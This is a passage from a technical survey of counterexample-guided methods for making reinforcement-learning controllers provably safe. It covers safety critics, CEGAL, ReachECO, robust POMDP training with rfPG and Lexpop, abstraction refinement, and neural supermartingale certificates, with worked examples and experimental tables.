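Repairs can cause new failures, as they did with the walker. The policy trained only on failing runs failed 145 times, more than three times as often as the original, because it had never learned the original's good behaviour. Training on both failing and successful runs worked better but took far longer than the targeted update. The 89 failures reported for the updated pendulum policy may be a misprint, since Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the search found none after the update in any of the tasks.

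A zero in this table means only that a search of 200 runs found no failure. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, distinguish falsifiers from verifiers. A falsifier, such as Bayesian optimisation, reports only real failures but may miss some. A verifier, as they define it, also reports only real failures, but it finds one for every unsafe policy, so a policy is safe if the verifier finds none. Both can guide retraining, but a falsifier cannot prove that the retrained policy is safe. VESPA's reachability analysis misses no failure within its horizon but may report spurious ones.

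Boetius and Leue describe a repair method that works with either tool. They assume that the environment is deterministic and define the safety value of an initial state s₀ as

V(s₀) = min c(s_t) over all steps t of the run,

where c(s) is at least 0 if s is safe and negative otherwise. For a car that must keep a distance of 2 metres, c could be the distance minus 2. If the distance shrinks from 10 to 5 to 1 metre during a run, the safety value is −1. The repair then maximises the expected return under the condition that V(s₀) ≥ 0 for every counterexample s₀ found so far.

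Solving this problem directly is difficult. Each change to the policy requires new simulations to calculate V, and gradients can become extremely large because the policy acts repeatedly over a long run. Boetius and Leue therefore replace V with a safety critic, a second network that learns to predict V from experience. Since the critic may be wrong, the method alternates between two updates:

1. Train the critic so that it predicts a negative value for every stored counterexample from which the current policy really fails.
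2. Train the policy to maximise its return while the critic predicts at least 0 for all stored counterexamples.

When the policy is safe from all of these states, the falsifier or verifier searches for new failures and adds them to the collection. The method keeps every counterexample, so it detects any old failure that a later repair brings back.

The critic can still forget the old failures, because they no longer occur after the first repair. The policy might then return to its original behaviour, which the critic now wrongly rates as safe. The next update would correct the critic, the policy would change again, and the cycle could repeat forever. Boetius and Leue suggest also training the critic on earlier unsafe runs, including those of previous policies. They have not tested the method in experiments, so it is unclear how well a critic works in practice.

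### Demonstrations

Sometimes there is no reward function, and the learner has to infer one from an expert's demonstrations. In apprenticeship learning, the reward of a state s is a weighted sum ω · f(s), where f(s) is a list of known features and the learner has to find the weights ω. Any policy π has expected features μ_π, the discounted sum of the features it meets over a run. With μ_E for the expert, the learner solves

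max over ω of min over π of ω · (μ_E − μ_π), with ‖ω‖ ≤ 1,

where π ranges over the policies it has tried so far. The solution is a reward function under which the expert beats all of them by the largest possible margin. The learner computes the best policy for this reward function, adds it to the list, and repeats the process until its policy is close to the expert.

Expert demonstrations usually show only successes, so they may not teach the learner that some states are dangerous. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives the example of an 8 × 8 grid with several unsafe cells. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal safely. It learned that the goal was valuable but treated unsafe cells like any others. Its policy entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 82.6%, compared with 24.6% for the expert's own policy.

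Their method, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), uses the model checker's counterexamples as demonstrations of what to avoid. For a counterexample c, μ_c denotes the expected features of its failing paths. CEGAL looks for weights that make two margins large at once:

max over ω of min ( ω · (μ_E − μ_π), ω · (μ_σ − μ_c) ), with ‖ω‖ ≤ 1,

where π and σ range over the safe policies found so far and c over the stored counterexamples. Under a good reward function, the expert should do better than the candidates, and the safe candidates should do better than the failing paths. To solve this problem, CEGAL combines the margins into the weighted sum

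k · ω · (μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k) · ω · (μ_σ − μ_c).

CEGAL starts with k = 1, which is equivalent to ordinary apprenticeship learning. If the new policy fails the check, CEGAL stores the counterexample and moves k halfway towards a lower bound, which is initially 0. If the policy passes, CEGAL keeps it as a safe candidate, raises the lower bound to the current k, and resets k to 1. It stops when a safe policy is close enough to the expert, or when k has almost reached the lower bound without producing another safe policy. In the second case, it returns the safe candidate closest to the expert.

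Each new reward function can change the policy everywhere, so new failures are common. CEGAL keeps all counterexamples to steer later policies away from them, but its guarantee comes from the list of safe candidates. The user supplies an initial safe policy, which may be as simple as standing still. The final policy is always safe in the model and at least as close to the expert as this initial policy.

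On the grid, CEGAL reduced the probability of entering an unsafe cell to 19.0% when the limit was 20%, and to 4.2% when the limit was 5%. Zhou and Li also tested it on CartPole, with the rule that the pole must not lean more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. They built the MDP from sampled data, so the probabilities below apply to that MDP, while the number of steps comes from runs in the original environment.

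| Policy | Probability of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall, so safety alone is a poor goal here. CEGAL keeps most of the performance until the limit becomes very strict, but it does not always find the best safe policy. Its policy for the 10% limit also satisfies the 30% limit, and is both safer and better performing than its policy for the 30% limit. On a mountain-car task with speed limits near the edges, ordinary apprenticeship learning broke the speed limits with probability 69.2% and reached the goal in 54 steps. With a 30% limit on that probability, CEGAL reduced it to 18.9% and needed 64 steps.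 With a 20% limit, the car no longer reached the goal within the 66 steps available.

### Repair without retraining

Retraining may not be necessary if the policy consists of parts that can be changed independently. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. Its method, ReachECO, changes the actions of individual cells and leaves the rest unchanged.

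When the verifier finds a set of states that leads to a failure, ReachECO searches for another action that avoids it. If none exists, it goes back one step and searches for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, then for three, and so on. A car already too close to an obstacle, for example, should have braked earlier. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for one assignment that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller. If no such assignment exists, ReachECO goes back further.

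A local repair can still cause new failures, because a different action leads to different states later. ReachECO therefore repeats the verification from the earliest step that the change affects, and it normally keeps earlier repairs as conditions for later ones.

Kresse and colleagues compared this approach with retraining on a cruise-control task, where a car must not hit the vehicle in front. In one set of experiments, all methods were given in advance the states from which a collision was unavoidable. ReachECO changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour and took 2 seconds. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on the verifier's counterexamples changed 96.9% and took 25 seconds, even though the training data also included safe examples from the original controller. For ordinary neural networks, fine-tuning changed 47.8% and took about half an hour. Both fine-tuning loops ended with a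 proof of safety, but they changed far more behaviour than fixing the failures required.

Without the advance knowledge, ReachECO still succeeded when it considered only full braking as a repair, and it changed 12.6% of the behaviour. STLGym, a method that fine-tunes a network with rewards based on the safety requirement, produced no controller that was safe in all test runs. Its training was unstable, and in some runs the reward fell sharply.

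ReachECO's precision depends on changing cells one at a time, and ordinary neural networks have no such cells. Its search also takes a lot of computation when a mistake leads to a failure only many steps later. With 11 possible actions and a large set of initial states, the cruise-control task required searches at least 11 steps deep, which was not feasible without the advance knowledge.

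## Training against the worst environment the checker can find

A policy that is safe in one model may fail if the real environment differs slightly. A simulator search like Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's may miss such failures. If the designer can list every environment the policy might face, a model checker can find the one where the policy does worst and prove that no other is worse. This environment is the counterexample, and the learner trains on it.

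### The robust value

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list a hidden-model POMDP. It contains finitely many POMDPs M₁, M₂, … with different transition probabilities and rewards but the same states, actions and observations, so the same FSC can run in all of them. The real environment is one of these POMDPs and stays the same throughout a run. The controller is not told which one it is in, though it may be able to infer this from its observations.

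The robust value of a controller π is its value in the worst environment,

J(π) = min over i of Jᵢ(π),

where Jᵢ(π) is the expected total reward or the probability of success in Mᵢ. The learner looks for a controller with a high robust value. Threshold safety also fits this definition. If Jᵢ(π) is the probability of □¬Bad in Mᵢ, a robust value above α means that π meets the requirement in every environment on the list.

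*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2025) studies the same kind of model and gives the example of experts who disagree about how to model the conservation of an endangered bird. Maximising the robust value avoids deciding how likely each expert is to be right. However, all experts must measure rewards on the same scale, or the policy may be biased towards one expert's model.

Bovy and colleagues also show that the environment's identity can be treated as a hidden part of the state, so choosing the worst environment amounts to choosing the worst initial belief. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that finding a robust policy over a finite horizon is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as solving a single POMDP over a finite horizon. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, as it already is for one POMDP.

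Galesloot and colleagues illustrate the robust value with a robot that has to reach an exit on a small grid. An obstacle is in one of three places, and each visit to it costs 100. The robot can't see its position, only whether it is at an exit, in the same row as the obstacle, or neither. Wind sometimes pushes it south. Galesloot and colleagues compared four controllers with two memory nodes each:

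| Controller optimised for | Obstacle in place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0 | −105 | 0 | −105 |
| Place 2 | −13 | −2 | −220 | −220 |
| Place 3 | −1 | −970 | 0 | −970 |
| All three places | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The controller for place 3 is nearly perfect in two environments, but in the other it hits the obstacle almost ten times per run on average. The robust controller uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is and moves up at least twice to counter the wind. Its value of −2 means it hits the obstacle with probability at most 2%, wherever the obstacle is.

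### Finding the worst environment without checking each one

The simplest way to compute the robust value is to check the induced Markov chain of every environment, but the number of environments grows quickly. With 17 independent yes-or-no options, there are already 131,072. Galesloot and colleagues' method, rfPG (robust finite-memory policy gradient), instead uses a merged model. For each state and action, it groups the environments where the action has the same effect and reward, and keeps one variant per group. In the obstacle example, a move from the starting cell has one variant, while a move from a cell that might contain the obstacle has two, with and without the penalty.

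Once the controller is fixed, the merged model is an MDP in which the only open choice is which variant applies at each step. A model checker can efficiently compute the choices that give the lowest value. This value is never higher than the robust value, because one option is to use the same environment's variants at every step. It may be lower if the choices combine variants from different environments. In that case the counterexample is spurious, because no single environment on the list behaves that way.

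Češka, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains*, introduced a way of refining such a merged model, which the tool PAYNT uses to find the worst environment. For each group of environments, starting with the whole list, it works as follows:

1. Compute the lowest value in the group's merged model.
2. If this value is no lower than the worst value already found for a real environment, discard the group.
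3. If the choices all fit one environment, record that environment and its value.
4. Otherwise, split the group in two and repeat the procedure for each half.

Suppose a robot has to cross two stretches of ground, and the two possible environments differ only in which stretch is icy. The robot crashes with probability 0.1 on ice and 0.01 on dry ground, so in either environment it stays safe with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The merged model allows ice on both stretches, so its worst-case probability of staying safe is 0.9² = 0.81. If the requirement is α = 0.8, this one check proves the robot is safe enough in both environments. If α = 0.85, the check is inconclusive, and PAYNT has to split the list.

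Suppose there are 20 stretches and the list includes every combination of icy and dry ground. The list then has more than a million environments, but the merged model needs only two variants per stretch. The worst choice is ice everywhere, which is already on the list, so no splitting is necessary.

Whether the merged model saves time depends on the problem. Češka and colleagues sorted 1,048,576 versions of a maze problem by whether the expected time to the goal was below a given limit. Checking them one by one took about 28,000 seconds, while using the merged model took 5 to 608 seconds, depending on the limit. However, for 576 versions of a communication protocol, the merged model was about four times as large as an average version. For one limit, using it took 333 seconds, while checking the versions one by one took 55. Češka and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any member of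 such a family meets a requirement is NP-complete, so some problems may need a huge number of splits.

### Improving the controller on the worst environment

rfPG represents the controller's action probabilities γ(a | n, z) and next-node probabilities δ(n′ | n, z) as softmax functions of adjustable parameters θ. After each check, it changes the parameters in the direction that improves the controller in the worst environment M_w:

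θ ← θ + η · ∇J_w(π),

where η is the step size. It computes the gradient by solving linear equations for the induced Markov chain, without sampling any runs. It takes ten such steps before it checks the controller again.

Improving the controller in one environment may make it worse in another, so the robust value does not rise at every step. Suppose a robot chooses once between left and right, and goes left with probability p. The goal is on the left in environment 1 and on the right in environment 2, so the values are p and 1 − p. The robust value is the smaller of the two, and its maximum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. If p = 0.45, environment 1 is the worst, and the gradient increases p. If the ten steps take p to 0.65, environment 2 becomes the worst, and the robust value falls from 0.45 to 0.35. The next round will then decrease p.

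At p = 0.5, both environments are equally bad, and any change in p makes one of them worse. The robust value has a kink there and no gradient, so rfPG uses a subgradient method, following the gradient for whichever environment the checker returns. Because the robust value can fall during training, rfPG stores the controller with the highest robust value so far and returns it when time runs out. This controller is not guaranteed to be the best possible.

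The example also shows why robust controllers may have to act at random. A robot that always goes left or always goes right has a robust value of 0.

### Average and worst-case performance

A designer could also combine all the environments into one large POMDP that selects one of them at random, and optimise average performance. Galesloot and colleagues compared rfPG with two baselines applied to this combined POMDP, the solver SAYNT and ordinary gradient ascent, on a grid with five obstacles and about 12,000 possible layouts. They trained each controller on the same ten layouts and then evaluated it on every layout.

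| Method | Average of the ten layouts | Worst of the ten | Worst of all layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYNT, combined POMDP | −101 | −219 | −284 |
| Gradient ascent, combined POMDP | −119 | −173 | −230 |
| rfPG on ten layouts | −133 | −149 | −220 |

rfPG has the worst average and the best worst case. Compared with gradient ascent on the combined POMDP, it gives up 14 points on average to gain 24 in the worst layout. When rfPG trained on the full list, its worst value improved further, to −206.

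In tests on six lists of environments, rfPG clearly beat the baselines on the three longest, which had about 6,000 to 131,000 environments. The best baseline reached about 80% of rfPG's value on two of these lists and 64% on the longest. On the three shorter lists, baselines trained on only ten environments sometimes matched or beat rfPG, probably because ten random environments are more likely to include the important ones when the list is short.

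### A growing collection of worst environments

rfPG trains only on the current worst environment, and its exact gradients become expensive when the environments have many states. Robust Lexpop, an extension of Lexpop by Hudák and colleagues, changes both of these. It trains a recurrent neural network on simulated runs and keeps a buffer of the worst environments from earlier rounds:

1. Start the buffer with a few random environments, usually six.
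2. Train the network with PPO on simulated runs from the environments in the buffer.
3. Extract an FSC from the network.
4. Use PAYNT to find the environment where this FSC has the lowest value.
5. Add that environment to the buffer and continue training the same network from step 2.

The checker examines the FSC rather than the network, so an environment may enter the buffer because of an extraction error. Training the network on that environment may not correct the error.

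Lexpop runs 256 simulations in parallel and divides them among the environments in the buffer, giving each environment 40% as many as the one added after it. With a long buffer, the newest environment gets about 154 simulations, the one before it 61, and the one before that 25. An environment's share falls below one simulation once six newer ones have joined the buffer. The network can therefore lose its ability to handle an old environment, but PAYNT can find that environment again if it becomes the worst one.

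### Where each method wins

Hudák and colleagues gave rfPG and Robust Lexpop one hour per problem and ran each with ten random seeds. The table shows interquartile means of the robust values, and higher is always better. The values for drone-2-6-1 are probabilities of reaching a target, and the others are expected rewards. Alergia and SIG are Lexpop's two extraction methods.

| Model | States | Environments | rfPG | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, SIG |
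|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

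The number of states matters more here than the number of environments. rfPG wins on the two models with the fewest states, although one of them has the most environments in the table. Exact gradients work well on small models, but rfPG has to solve equations over the complete state space for every update. Lexpop needs only simulated runs for training and uses exact computation only in the check.

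The two largest gaps are partly due to differences in controller memory. On drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, rfPG could not finish its first round with its usual controllers, so Hudák and colleagues limited it to one memory node. Lexpop's SIG controllers had ten nodes on drone-2-6-1 and about five on moving_obstacles. These results show that rfPG does not scale to such models within an hour, but they do not show how well its larger controllers would perform with more time. On avoid, the difference between rfPG and the SIG version of Lexpop was not statistically significant.

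Lexpop loses more value in extraction here than with a single POMDP, because the memory also has to track which environment the controller might be in. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the FSC grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues replaced the FSC's discrete memory with continuous memory, the imitation performed as well as the original network, so the limit on memory caused the gap.

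### Worst environments compared with random ones

Both groups tested whether it matters that the checker selects the worst environment. Galesloot and colleagues used a random environment instead in each round of rfPG, which resembles domain randomization, a common technique that varies the simulator during training. Random selection did almost as well on the network model, which has 140 environments. On a model of an electronic component's power manager, which has about 131,000 environments, it led to much lower robust values that also fluctuated widely during training.

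Hudák and colleagues found a similar effect with Lexpop on drone-2-6-1. Training on random environments became unstable, and the FSC's robust value was far below the network's value in its training environments. Training on the worst environments was more stable and produced a much better FSC. The counterexamples helped more here than in VESPA. A random choice from thousands of environments is unlikely to include the few hardest ones.

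### What the lower bound covers

If the checker computes a robust value of v for a controller, the controller's value is at least v in every environment on the list. Its average value is also at least v if the real environment is drawn at random from the list, whatever the probabilities, because an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

The bound does not apply if the environment changes during a run. In the example with two stretches of ground, the robust value is 0.891, but a robot that meets ice on both stretches is safe with probability only 0.81. The bound from the merged model before any splitting would cover this case because it allows a different environment at each step. Many methods for robust POMDPs assume such changes. Galesloot and colleagues consider this assumption too pessimistic when the real environment is unknown but fixed.

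The guarantee also does not cover environments missing from the list. The rfPG controller trained on ten obstacle layouts had a proven value of at least −149 in all ten, but its value fell to −220 in the worst of the other layouts. It still did better there than the baselines, so training on worst cases can help in unfamiliar environments, though this is an experimental result and not a guarantee. According to AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), the tests so far use simulated problems with discrete states.

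An environment between two listed ones may be worse than both. Suppose there is wind at each step with probability p, and a robot leans into the wind if it feels any on the first step. The robot falls only if there is wind on the first step and none on the second, which happens with probability p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but 0.25 for p = 0.5. A list with only p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 would give a lower bound of 0.91 on the probability of staying upright, although the true probability could be as low as 0.75.

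## Continuous states: refined abstractions and learned certificates

A car's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states, and a model checker cannot solve one equation for each. VESPA avoids this by following whole regions of states forward, but only for a fixed number of steps.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two general ways to verify systems with continuous states. One is to build a finite abstraction, a model with a known relation to the continuous system, and run an ordinary model checker on it. The other is to find a certificate, a function over states whose properties prove that the system meets the requirement, without using a finite model. Either method can serve as the checking step in the counterexample-guided loop.

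### Training on boxes of states

Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, a paper from 2022, brought abstraction refinement into the training of neural policies. Their method divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the current box as input instead of the exact state. The network therefore picks the same action everywhere in a box, and the checker needs to evaluate it only once per box. One round works as follows:

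1. Train the network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, find the box that contains the current state, let the network pick an action for that box, and apply the action to the exact state.
2. Build a graph with one node per box. Draw an edge between two boxes if the network's action can move some state in one to some state in the other.
3. Check the requirements on this graph. They are written in ACTL, a temporal logic for properties that must hold on all paths.
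4. If a requirement fails, split the boxes where it fails and continue training on the finer boxes.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the split with a car whose position lies between −1.0 and −0.8 and whose velocity lies between −0.5 and −0.3. When the check fails in this box, four boxes of half the width and height replace it. Suppose each step adds 0.1 times the velocity to the position, and a position below −1.0 counts as a failure. From the large box, the car can reach any position from −1.05 to −0.83, so the graph has an edge from this box to failure. After the split, the two boxes with positions between −0.9 and −0.8 lead only to safe positions, between −0.95 and −0.83. The other two boxes still have an edge to failure, which reflects a real danger because a car at −1.0 that moves left leaves the track. With further training, the network can learn to brake before it enters those two boxes.

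Splitting a box removes spurious failures, as in the method of Clarke and colleagues, and lets the policy act differently in each part. Because retraining changes the policy, the checker has to test all requirements again in every round. Once they all pass, they also hold for the continuous system, because every real run has a matching path in the graph.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on six classic control tasks. For each task, they trained one policy on boxes and another with the corresponding ordinary algorithm. The policies trained on boxes were easier to verify and more reliable, and their rewards were competitive.

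These results apply to deterministic systems, in which the state and action determine the next state. With random disturbances, a finite model needs transition probabilities, which are only approximate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, point out that the approximation error builds up with every step. The finite model therefore has to grow with the time horizon, which limits most such methods to a fixed number of steps.

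### A certificate for noisy systems

Žikelić and colleagues avoid the finite model by using a certificate that covers runs of any length. They consider systems of the form

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t), ω_t),

where π is the policy and ω_t is a random disturbance from a known distribution. The policy sees the full state and has no memory. The system must reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. A reach-avoid supermartingale for this requirement is a continuous function V over states with four properties:

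- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
- There is an ε > 0 such that E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), where x′ is the random next state.

In probability theory, a supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

For p = 0.95, the level 1/(1 − p) is 20. To bound the probability of failure, we follow a run until it reaches the target or V reaches at least 20. Until then, V falls on average at every step, so its expected value at the end is no higher than its starting value, which is at most 1. Let q be the probability that the run ends because V has reached at least 20. Since V is never negative, its expected value at the end is at least 20q, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 1/20. A run can enter an unsafe state only if V reaches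 at least 20, so the policy fails with probability at most 5%. The same argument gives a bound of 1 − p for any p below 1.

The run also has to end. V starts at no more than 1, cannot become negative, and falls by at least ε in expectation at each step. The expected number of steps is therefore at most 1/ε, and the run ends with probability 1, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.95.

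As a small example, take a robot one metre from its charging dock, with a cliff edge four metres from the dock. Each step takes it a metre closer to the dock with probability 0.8 and a metre further away with probability 0.2. Let V(x) = 3^(x−1), where x is the distance from the dock. This gives 1 at the start and 27 at the cliff. The expected next value is

0.8 · V(x)/3 + 0.2 · 3V(x) ≈ 0.87 · V(x),

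so V falls by about 13% on average at every step. The robot therefore goes over the cliff with probability at most 1/27, or 3.7%. The true probability is 1.2%. Such a bound can be loose, and the lack of a certificate does not show that a policy is unsafe.

For threshold safety without a goal, the target set is empty and ε can be 0. V is then a stochastic barrier function, an older kind of certificate that engineers usually computed for systems with polynomial dynamics. Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network, which can be used with more general dynamics.

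### From grid points to all states

A computer can evaluate V at only finitely many points, but the last condition has to hold at every state. Lipschitz constants make it possible to extend checks at those points to the states around them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

Žikelić and colleagues lay a grid over the state space so that every state x lies within a distance τ, the mesh size, of some grid point. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. Moving from the grid point to x changes

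- the action by at most L_π · τ,
- the next state by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ,
- the value of V at the next state by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ,
- the value of V at the current state by at most L_V · τ.

The expected decrease therefore differs between the two states by at most τK, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK on average at every relevant grid point, it also falls everywhere else. For example, with L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, K is 10, so a mesh of 0.01 requires a decrease of more than 0.1. A grid point where V falls by only 0.04 fails this test, although V may well fall at all nearby states. Reducing the mesh to 0.002 lowers the threshold to 0.02, so the same point passes, but a two-dimensional grid then has 25 times as many points.

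The verifier also needs the expected value of V at the next state, for which there is no formula when V is a neural network. It divides the possible disturbances into intervals, computes an upper bound on V for each, and weights the bounds by the intervals' probabilities. For the conditions on initial and unsafe states, it computes bounds on V over whole grid cells.

### How violations return to the learner

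The loop starts with a policy that PPO has trained to reach the target and avoid unsafe states. The learner then trains the policy and the certificate together. Its loss function adds up how far V violates the conditions at a stored set of points and penalizes large Lipschitz constants. If the verifier finds a violation, it adds the grid point or the corners of the cell to the set. The learner then trains again, and the verifier uses a finer grid in the next round.

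A counterexample in this loop refutes the pair of policy and certificate, not the policy alone. The learner can change either the policy, so that V falls at the violating point, or V itself. If the violation comes only from the coarseness of the grid, neither needs to change.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks with two-dimensional states and a three-hour limit. It certified a probability of 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance. They also tried a baseline that trained a certificate only for reaching the target and derived a safety bound from it afterwards. The baseline certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and gave no bound on the third, so training for reaching the target and safety together gave better results on all three.

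Another experiment started from poorly trained policies. The learner failed on all three tasks when it could change only the certificate. When it could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% on the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% on collision avoidance after three, but still failed on the pendulum. Counterexamples can therefore repair a policy, as long as it is reasonably good to begin with.

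### Why high probabilities needed a new certificate

Safety-critical systems may need far higher probabilities than 93%, and these make the grid check much harder. V has to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe set, so its Lipschitz constant is at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1) / d,

where d is the distance between the two sets. If d = 1, this is 19 for p = 0.95 and 999,999 for p = 0.999999. The mesh has to shrink accordingly.

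Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The new function V must be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe set, and it must satisfy

ln E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

The exponential of a logarithmic certificate is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same bound applies. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant falls to ln(1/(1 − p))/d. With d = 1, this is 3.0 for p = 0.95 and only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. In the example of the robot near the cliff, the ordinary certificate gets steeper with every metre, while its logarithm is a straight line with slope ln 3, or about 1.1. Badings and colleagues calculate that, in one case with p = 0.9999, the logarithmic check works with a grid more than 60 times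 coarser in each dimension.

They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. Computing the exact constant is intractable, so Žikelić and colleagues multiplied the worst cases of the individual layers. The product can be far too large, because the worst cases of two layers may involve different neurons. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first input has weights 4 and −1 to the hidden neurons, which have weights 1 and 2 to the output. The worst case is 4 + 1 = 5 for the first layer and 2 for the second, which gives a constant of 10. But the weight of 4 leads to the hidden neuron with the smaller weight to the output. Multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding the products gives 4 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 6. The ReLU activation function is the average of x and |x|, and using this lowers the bound further to 4, the true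 constant for this network.

The third improvement refines the grid selectively. If a condition fails at the grid point itself, which Badings and colleagues call a hard violation, no finer grid can help. If it fails only because of the safety margin, a finer grid may resolve it. The verifier splits only the cells with violations, by an amount that depends on how badly they fail. As soon as it finds a hard violation, it stops splitting and returns all current violations to the learner. This separates spurious counterexamples from real ones before the learner trains on them.

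The table shows the highest probability each version could certify on tasks with two-dimensional states, and the average time. Each version had 30 minutes per run, and at least eight of ten runs had to succeed.

| Task | Neither improvement | Tighter constants only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
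| Linear system, harder layout | – | – | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 90% (191 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99% (391 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, but the harder layout required both improvements. With three-dimensional states, the full method certified 99.9999% for one system in about 454 seconds. For a planar robot, it reached 99.99% in 400 seconds but did not reach 99.9999%. On a four-dimensional task, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

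### Continuous time

All these certificates describe a system that moves in discrete steps, so they do not cover what happens between two steps. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, consider systems described by a stochastic differential equation,

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW,

where the drift f is the average motion under the policy, W is continuous random noise and g sets its strength. There is no next step, so the expected decrease becomes a condition on the generator, the expected rate of change of V. In one dimension, it is

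GV(x) = f(x) · V′(x) + ½ · g(x)² · V″(x),

and it has to be negative outside the target. The second term is there because noise raises the average of V wherever V curves upwards.

Suppose the robot now drifts towards its dock at one metre per second, with g = 1, and let V(x) = e^(1.1(x−1)). The drift contributes −1.1 · V and the noise contributes ½ · 1.1² · V ≈ 0.6 · V, so GV ≈ −0.5 · V, which is negative. V is again 1 at the start and about 27 at the cliff, so the bound of 1/27 still holds, and it now covers every moment of the run. In general, if V is at most a at the start and at least b in the unsafe set, the probability of success is at least 1 − a/b.

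The verifier computes bounds on V and GV over cells and splits the cells where the check is inconclusive. Neustroev and colleagues certify a fixed policy. They train the certificate on random points and do not return the violating cells to the learner. Their two examples have two-dimensional states. Training needed about 3 verifications of about 15 seconds each for an inverted pendulum with a neural policy, and about 11 verifications of about 21 seconds each for a system with noise proportional to its state.

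*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of certificate but merges the learner with the checker. Its loss function uses bounds on the worst violation in each cell instead of violations at sampled points. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold in every cell and the certificate is valid, so no separate check is necessary. Cells with a positive loss serve as counterexamples and influence training directly. The method regularly splits the worst of these cells and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin.

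Kong and colleagues also train the policy this way. With a required probability of 95%, training took about five minutes for an inverted pendulum, four hours for a chaotic three-dimensional system, and 23 hours for a three-dimensional model of a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight.

### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a second network alongside the policy to estimate the value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, this function contains a certificate.

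In the simplest case, the system earns a reward of 1 at every step in a target that it never leaves, and 0 elsewhere. With discount factor γ, the value is 1/(1 − γ) inside the target and lower outside, since the rewards start later. If the policy is certain to reach the target, the value rises on average with every step towards it. The function

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(s)

is therefore never negative and falls on average until the target is reached, as a certificate should. If the expected time to the target is bounded, the fall is at least some fixed ε. Abate and colleagues extend this to all requirements in linear temporal logic, including those that require the system to visit a region again and again.

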